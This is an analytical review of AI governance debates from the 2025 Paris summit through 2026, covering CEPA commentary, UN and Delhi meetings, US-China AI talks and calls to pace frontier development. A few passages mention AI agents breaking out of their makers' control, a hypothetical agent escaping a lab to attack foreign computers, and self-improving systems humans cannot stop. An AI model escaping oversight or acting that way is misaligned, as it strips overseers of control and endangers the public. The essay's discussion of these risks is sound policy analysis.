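Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, and Anja Manuel, the executive director of the Aspen Strategy Group, were co-chairs of CEPA's initiative on transatlantic technology and trade. Writing for CEPA in the week of the summit, they proposed that Europe and the United States align their AI standards "narrowly to prevent national security harms". They said Bletchley and the Hiroshima process had made a start on this, and pointed to the safety institutes that several governments had set up. Like Chavez, they opposed American limits on chip sales to allies such as Poland and Estonia.

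Bildt and Manuel's proposal had a fair chance of surviving the turn to innovation. Vance promised in Paris to work with allies against the misuse of AI by authoritarian regimes, and Britain refused to sign the declaration partly because it said too little about security. But Bildt and Manuel describe the danger as AI "in the wrong hands", which covers an enemy or a criminal but not a system that its own developer cannot control.

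Anda Bologa, a CEPA fellow who attended the summit, came closest to agreeing with its critics. In CEPA's *From AI to Digital Tax, Europe and US Clash on Tech*, she asked whether the race for AI would "overshadow the urgent push for guardrails" and concluded that the major powers were reluctant to accept meaningful limits. She feared for democracy, privacy and fairness, and worried that smaller countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America would end up in exploitative data deals because they lacked the infrastructure to compete.

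Bologa saw a dilemma for Brussels, which withdrew its planned AI Liability Directive just after the summit. If it conceded too much to Washington, it would lose the moral credibility behind its influence over technology rules, and if it conceded too little, Trump might impose tariffs. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for Carnegie Europe, put more weight on the first danger, warning that deregulation could erode democratic oversight and the EU's standing as a setter of norms. Bologa remained undecided. When Europe was considering pausing the AI Act, she wrote in *The Washington Effect* that neither going ahead nor pausing "offers certainty".

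Luukas Ilves, a former Estonian government chief information officer, wrote a 2025 article for CEPA on the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan. It doesn't discuss the summit, but it shows what the turn to innovation could mean for binding law. Ilves wanted to keep the AI Act's division by risk but make the process faster. Low-risk uses of AI would face minimal obligations, and high-risk uses would go through 30-day audits with pre-certified templates. A decision by one national authority would be valid throughout the EU.

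Ilves also wanted Europe to lead a "rest of the world" coalition for open, rules-based AI, with partners such as Canada, Japan and Ukraine. This resembles Macron's third way, except that Ilves would give American cloud companies full access to the European market if they kept data in Europe, did research there and met its security rules.

Like Ilves, Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) criticizes overregulation, and it calls the 2026 amendments to the Act "more cosmetic than real".

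### Gain or loss

The critics' most concrete complaint concerns AI companies' promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, points out that the summit programme had no place for the companies to report back. Caroli found that many had kept the promise but that none presented its framework at the summit, preferring to show new products. This was a loss because publicity is one of the few pressures that can make a company keep a voluntary commitment, and the summit was the obvious occasion for it.

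Just before the summit, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, had published the first International AI Safety Report, written with more than a hundred contributors. Torchio and Tasin found it telling that the declaration still contained no substantial safety commitments. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, described it as "centrally coordination against AI Safety". That description fits Vance's speech better than the declaration, which neglected safety but did not oppose it. Experts still discussed loss of control over AI at the side events, and China announced its own counterpart to the safety institutes.

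Those who welcomed the change wanted very different things. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting European-style precaution and considered the earlier summits pessimistic. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, regarded the supposed triumph of innovation over regulation as only part of what had happened. Tasioulas and colleagues were glad to hear less about existential threats because it left room for human rights, sustainability and the future of work. But they wanted democracies to regulate AI together, so they too were disappointed with the summit.

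CEPA's authors answered some of these concerns. Chavez and Ilves both proposed ways to keep democracies working together, and Bildt and Manuel made a proposal on security. Ilves also responded in detail to the complaint about overregulation, while Bologa shared the fear that competition would crowd out protections for citizens. None of them addressed the Seoul commitments, Bengio's report, the possibility that developers might lose control of advanced systems, or AI's environmental impact, which the Oxford scholars thought had received too little attention.

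The new emphasis spread beyond the AI summits. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) found that the G7's statement on AI from its 2025 summit in Canada never uses the word "safety". A word count is crude evidence of a shift, and the G7's reporting framework for developers continued. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Peter Wildeford advised against treating safety concerns as obsolete, because the consensus on AI had changed every year since 2022 and such swings rarely last.

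## After Paris: New Delhi, Geneva and US-China talks, 2026

India, which had co-hosted the Paris summit, held the next one in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. The agenda centred on access to AI for developing countries and on its practical uses, with safety as one theme among several. The closing declaration was voluntary and general, which helps explain why the United States, Britain and China could all endorse it. The United States still opposed common rules, and Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, told the summit that it rejected global governance of AI.

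### The American offer

The United States did offer technology, through an export programme that packages American chips, cloud services and models for partner countries to buy. Chavez had asked for an American offer a year before, and he got one in the sense that Washington was now competing for the countries Macron wanted in his third way. But Chavez had imagined the United States investing in joint projects and respecting its partners' self-determination. A country that buys the American package gets good technology but still depends on American companies and on the government that regulates their exports.

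By October 2026 Europeans had a concrete reason to worry about that dependence. Reiners (2026) wrote in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, published by CEPA, that a brief shutoff of leading American AI models had increased Europe's desire for AI sovereignty. The "kill switch" is the power to cut foreign customers off from technology they rely on. Like Chavez, Reiners thinks Washington could address the problem.

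The danger varies across the parts of the American offer. A partner could lose access overnight to a model that runs on an American company's servers. Chips in the partner's own data centre would keep working for years, though it might struggle to buy more. A promise from Washington never to use the switch would help, but a later administration could withdraw it. European customers would be better protected if they could run the models on machines they control.

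### Geneva and the search for standards

In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where Switzerland will also host the 2027 leaders' summit. The General Assembly had created the dialogue in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts. Every UN member can take part, including the smaller countries whose weak position had worried Bologa in Paris. The dialogue cannot make binding rules.

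James Lewis, a distinguished fellow at CEPA, thinks the UN is the wrong place to start negotiating because its membership is too diffuse. In CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, which Bandwidth published on 31 August 2026, he also warned against a "Davos-style format" in which company leaders sit as equals with states. Lewis did not mention the AI summits, but his objection applies to them because companies have made pledges alongside governments there. Keeping companies out would have a drawback, however, since they build the models, know most about them, and made the promise to publish safety frameworks.

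A few days earlier, on 26 August, Bandwidth had published "What Counts as Safe AI?". According to the summary on CEPA's index page, governments are struggling to agree on safety standards, and companies and customers are moving ahead without them. The claim about governments is largely right, since the safety institutes have agreed on how to run a test but not on what result would make a model safe enough to release.

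The second half has less support, at least for the largest developers. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. They did not reach an agreement, even though both had a strong interest in showing that they could manage without government standards.

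Labels on AI-generated content are one of the few measures that governments have widely adopted, and the Hiroshima code also asks developers to use them. The index summary of "AI's Rubberstamp", a Bandwidth article from 10 September, says that labelling rules are spreading but warns that the results may mislead.

### Lewis's doubts about an AI treaty

Lewis was responding to news that American researchers had used AI to design new viruses for the first time. The viruses attack only bacteria such as *E. coli*, but the work prompted calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons. Lewis considered these calls premature, "an expression of emotion and concern rather than an effective policy proposal".

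Lewis thinks an agreement would need leaders who see the danger in the same way, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They would also have to agree to act and to keep the number of participants small. He found little sign of this in 2026. China had expressed concern about AI as a weapon but seemed to believe it could manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's thinking was unclear. A deal without China would have limited value, yet Lewis suspected that China might enter talks mainly to hold back the United States. He recalled that in conventional arms talks, China had proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

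Lewis could imagine two kinds of agreement. In one, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States would promise not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons. He thought this unlikely while the Trump administration preferred to talk about trade. The other would set technical thresholds, as the Missile Technology Control Regime does for the range and payload of missiles. But nobody understands AI well enough to choose thresholds that would last.

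Experience with the EU's AI Act supports him on thresholds. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers keep learning to get more from the same computing power, so a model below the threshold today may be able to do what only models above it could do a few years ago.

His account of biological weapons is weaker. Lewis argues that they are easy to make but hard to use, because they may infect the attacker, and that nobody has used one except "in a salad bar and a subway car". The last claim is wrong. The Japanese army spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The best-known subway attack, in Tokyo in 1995, used a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon.

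The fear of infecting one's own side also restrains a government more than a terrorist. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, attributes the danger mainly to terrorists and rogue actors, who could design a new pathogen more easily with a capable model. Lewis is right that delivering a weapon would still be difficult, but it is unwise to rely on that alone.

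Lewis would amend existing treaties rather than create a new one, beginning with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Its advantage is that China, Russia and the United States already belong to it. But an amended convention would face the same problems as the current one, which has no system of inspections. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Lewis himself stresses that it is hard to verify anything in this field without consent, because breweries and weapons makers can use the same equipment. He cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which satellite images and soil samples had seemed to link to biological weapons.

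Other writers dispute his claim that the great powers see the danger differently. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that China had begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's. GCSP finds that almost no government disputes the biological danger, and that Chinese regulators and American legislators would recognise the same worries about mass persuasion and about systems their operators cannot control.

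In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, a Pacific Forum policy brief, Goldsmith sees open-source models as a shared concern for the US and China because they spread advanced biological capabilities widely. Once a developer releases such a model, neither government can recall the copies.

This evidence shows that Chinese scientists and officials take the risks seriously, but GCSP concedes that "shared anxiety is not a policy". Lewis's test is harder to pass because he asks what the countries' leaders would give up.

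### What CEPA's fellows expected from Trump and Xi

President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At a press briefing that CEPA held before the Beijing meeting, Lewis expected "no big breakthrough" because both sides believed they were winning and had little reason to make concessions. He thought China might give something in return for looser American controls on AI but would mostly offer to buy American goods.

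Lewis also doubted that those controls achieved much. He called the limits on chip sales "kind of a feel-good for Congress" and said their main effect had been to push China into building its own capacity. He thought access to American AI services mattered more. Sarah Cook, an independent analyst of China, raised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. She said American companies had reported tens of thousands of accounts querying Anthropic's Claude for this purpose, and that it would be "strategically unwise" to discuss cooperation on AI without bringing it up.

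Nine contributors returned to the subject on 21 September, just before Xi's visit to Washington, in the Bandwidth article *AI Safety: Little Hope for a US-China Deal* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026). Autonomous AI agents had by then broken out of their makers' control, and the subject was high on the agenda. Lewis again predicted that each side would press for concessions while making as few as possible.

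Kevin Allison, a senior fellow, gave the most precise forecast, expecting "at best, a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks". He argued that the two governments define risk differently and that Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. Elly Rostoum saw little interest on either side in working together on cybersecurity, even though AI developers had called it urgent. She recalled that the two countries had agreed in the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other, but thought the agreement had lost nearly all of whatever force it once had.

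Emily Otto was more hopeful than the headline. She accepted that the two governments define safety differently but saw common ground in the control problem, the difficulty of making an advanced system do what people intend. She argued that if AI began to improve itself and followed imprecise instructions to a catastrophic result, either country would try frantically to stop it.

### What the two governments agreed

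The September meeting produced almost exactly what Allison had described as the best case. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Washington had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, which correspond to the framework for talks and the hotline he had described. The headline of Allison's article was therefore too pessimistic about the chance of an agreement. It was about right on the content, since neither arrangement limits what a laboratory in either country may build.

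Officials claimed more after the November meeting in Shenzhen but put less in writing. Both sides used phrases that are compatible with almost any policy. Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China, in its account of the meeting, said AI should remain "always under human control", according to the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

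Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. When Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The agreement Bessent described would cover far more decisions, but other governments have only his statement as evidence of it.

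The forecast has held up so far. A channel for reporting incidents could still be valuable if, for instance, an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other. Its value would depend on what each government counts as an incident and how quickly it reports one.

### Cooperation without trust

Several American writers had argued before the September meeting that such modest arrangements were worthwhile. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommended "AI safety in parallel", which he called modest and pragmatic but vital. Thorbecke, in a September column carried by Jewish World Review, wanted each side to learn enough about the other's fears and precautions "to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration". She thought this would work only if the two governments kept safety out of their economic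 competition. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's technology.

The Carnegie Endowment took a similar view. It rejected any exchange of "chips for safety", in which Washington would loosen its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and it considered a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. These writers expected roughly what Allison did, but they thought a dialogue and a hotline would be worthwhile, while Bandwidth's headline presented anything that small as a disappointment. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was also cautious, but its title continued "Don't count them out either".

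Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, went further and argued for a safety pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. She said the pact would not require trust, but that each side would need enough confidence that the other was also restrained.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* considers such confidence out of reach. It argues that China is very unlikely to accept limits on its ability to catch up, that nobody could verify an agreement, and that China would probably break it. This is a serious objection to Wagman's brakes, because a government has to know whether the other side has really stopped. It matters much less for a dialogue or a hotline, which either side can use without knowing what goes on in the other's data centres.

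### Whether to slow down

The strongest demand for restraint in 2026 came from the companies building frontier AI. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument from June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic feared that self-improving AI systems would make humans more likely to lose control. It added that without international coordination, companies and governments would have to make safety decisions under competitive pressure.

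The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, disputes that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. Anthropic's case does not depend on such a system, because one that was merely hard to stop could also do great harm.

In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) saw merit in the complaints that followed, including that the signatories were naive about China and that the companies could in theory stop the work themselves.

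Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the fullest case for slowing AI development in an essay on 12 September. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that he wanted to pace the growth of AI's capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", and called for independent auditors and global cooperation on rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that development should be slower. But *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) described mixed reactions from policymakers. Trump dismissed the idea, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

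Bandwidth published "AI: Let's Not Pause Progress" on 1 October. According to the summary on the index page, "pacing or banning" AI development involves risks and could forgo benefits. Amodei would accept part of this, since he also expects great benefits from AI. But he did not propose a ban, and he predicted that progress would "still seem fast" at the slower pace. A modest delay would mostly postpone the benefits, while some of the harms he fears could be permanent. A slowdown is harder to defend if only one country observes it, and Amodei has warned that Chinese dominance in AI could threaten national security.

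The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the pace of development in their September dialogue. It suggested they start with shared research and a way to define urgent safety concerns.

Otto proposed that the United States go first by barring American laboratories from fully automating their research and development, and by cutting the networks used to train and test advanced AI off from the outside world. Her proposal directly addresses loss of control, which CEPA's writers had not mentioned after the Paris summit. Washington could adopt both rules without waiting for Beijing, but American laboratories would then be bound by them while their Chinese competitors remained free to automate.
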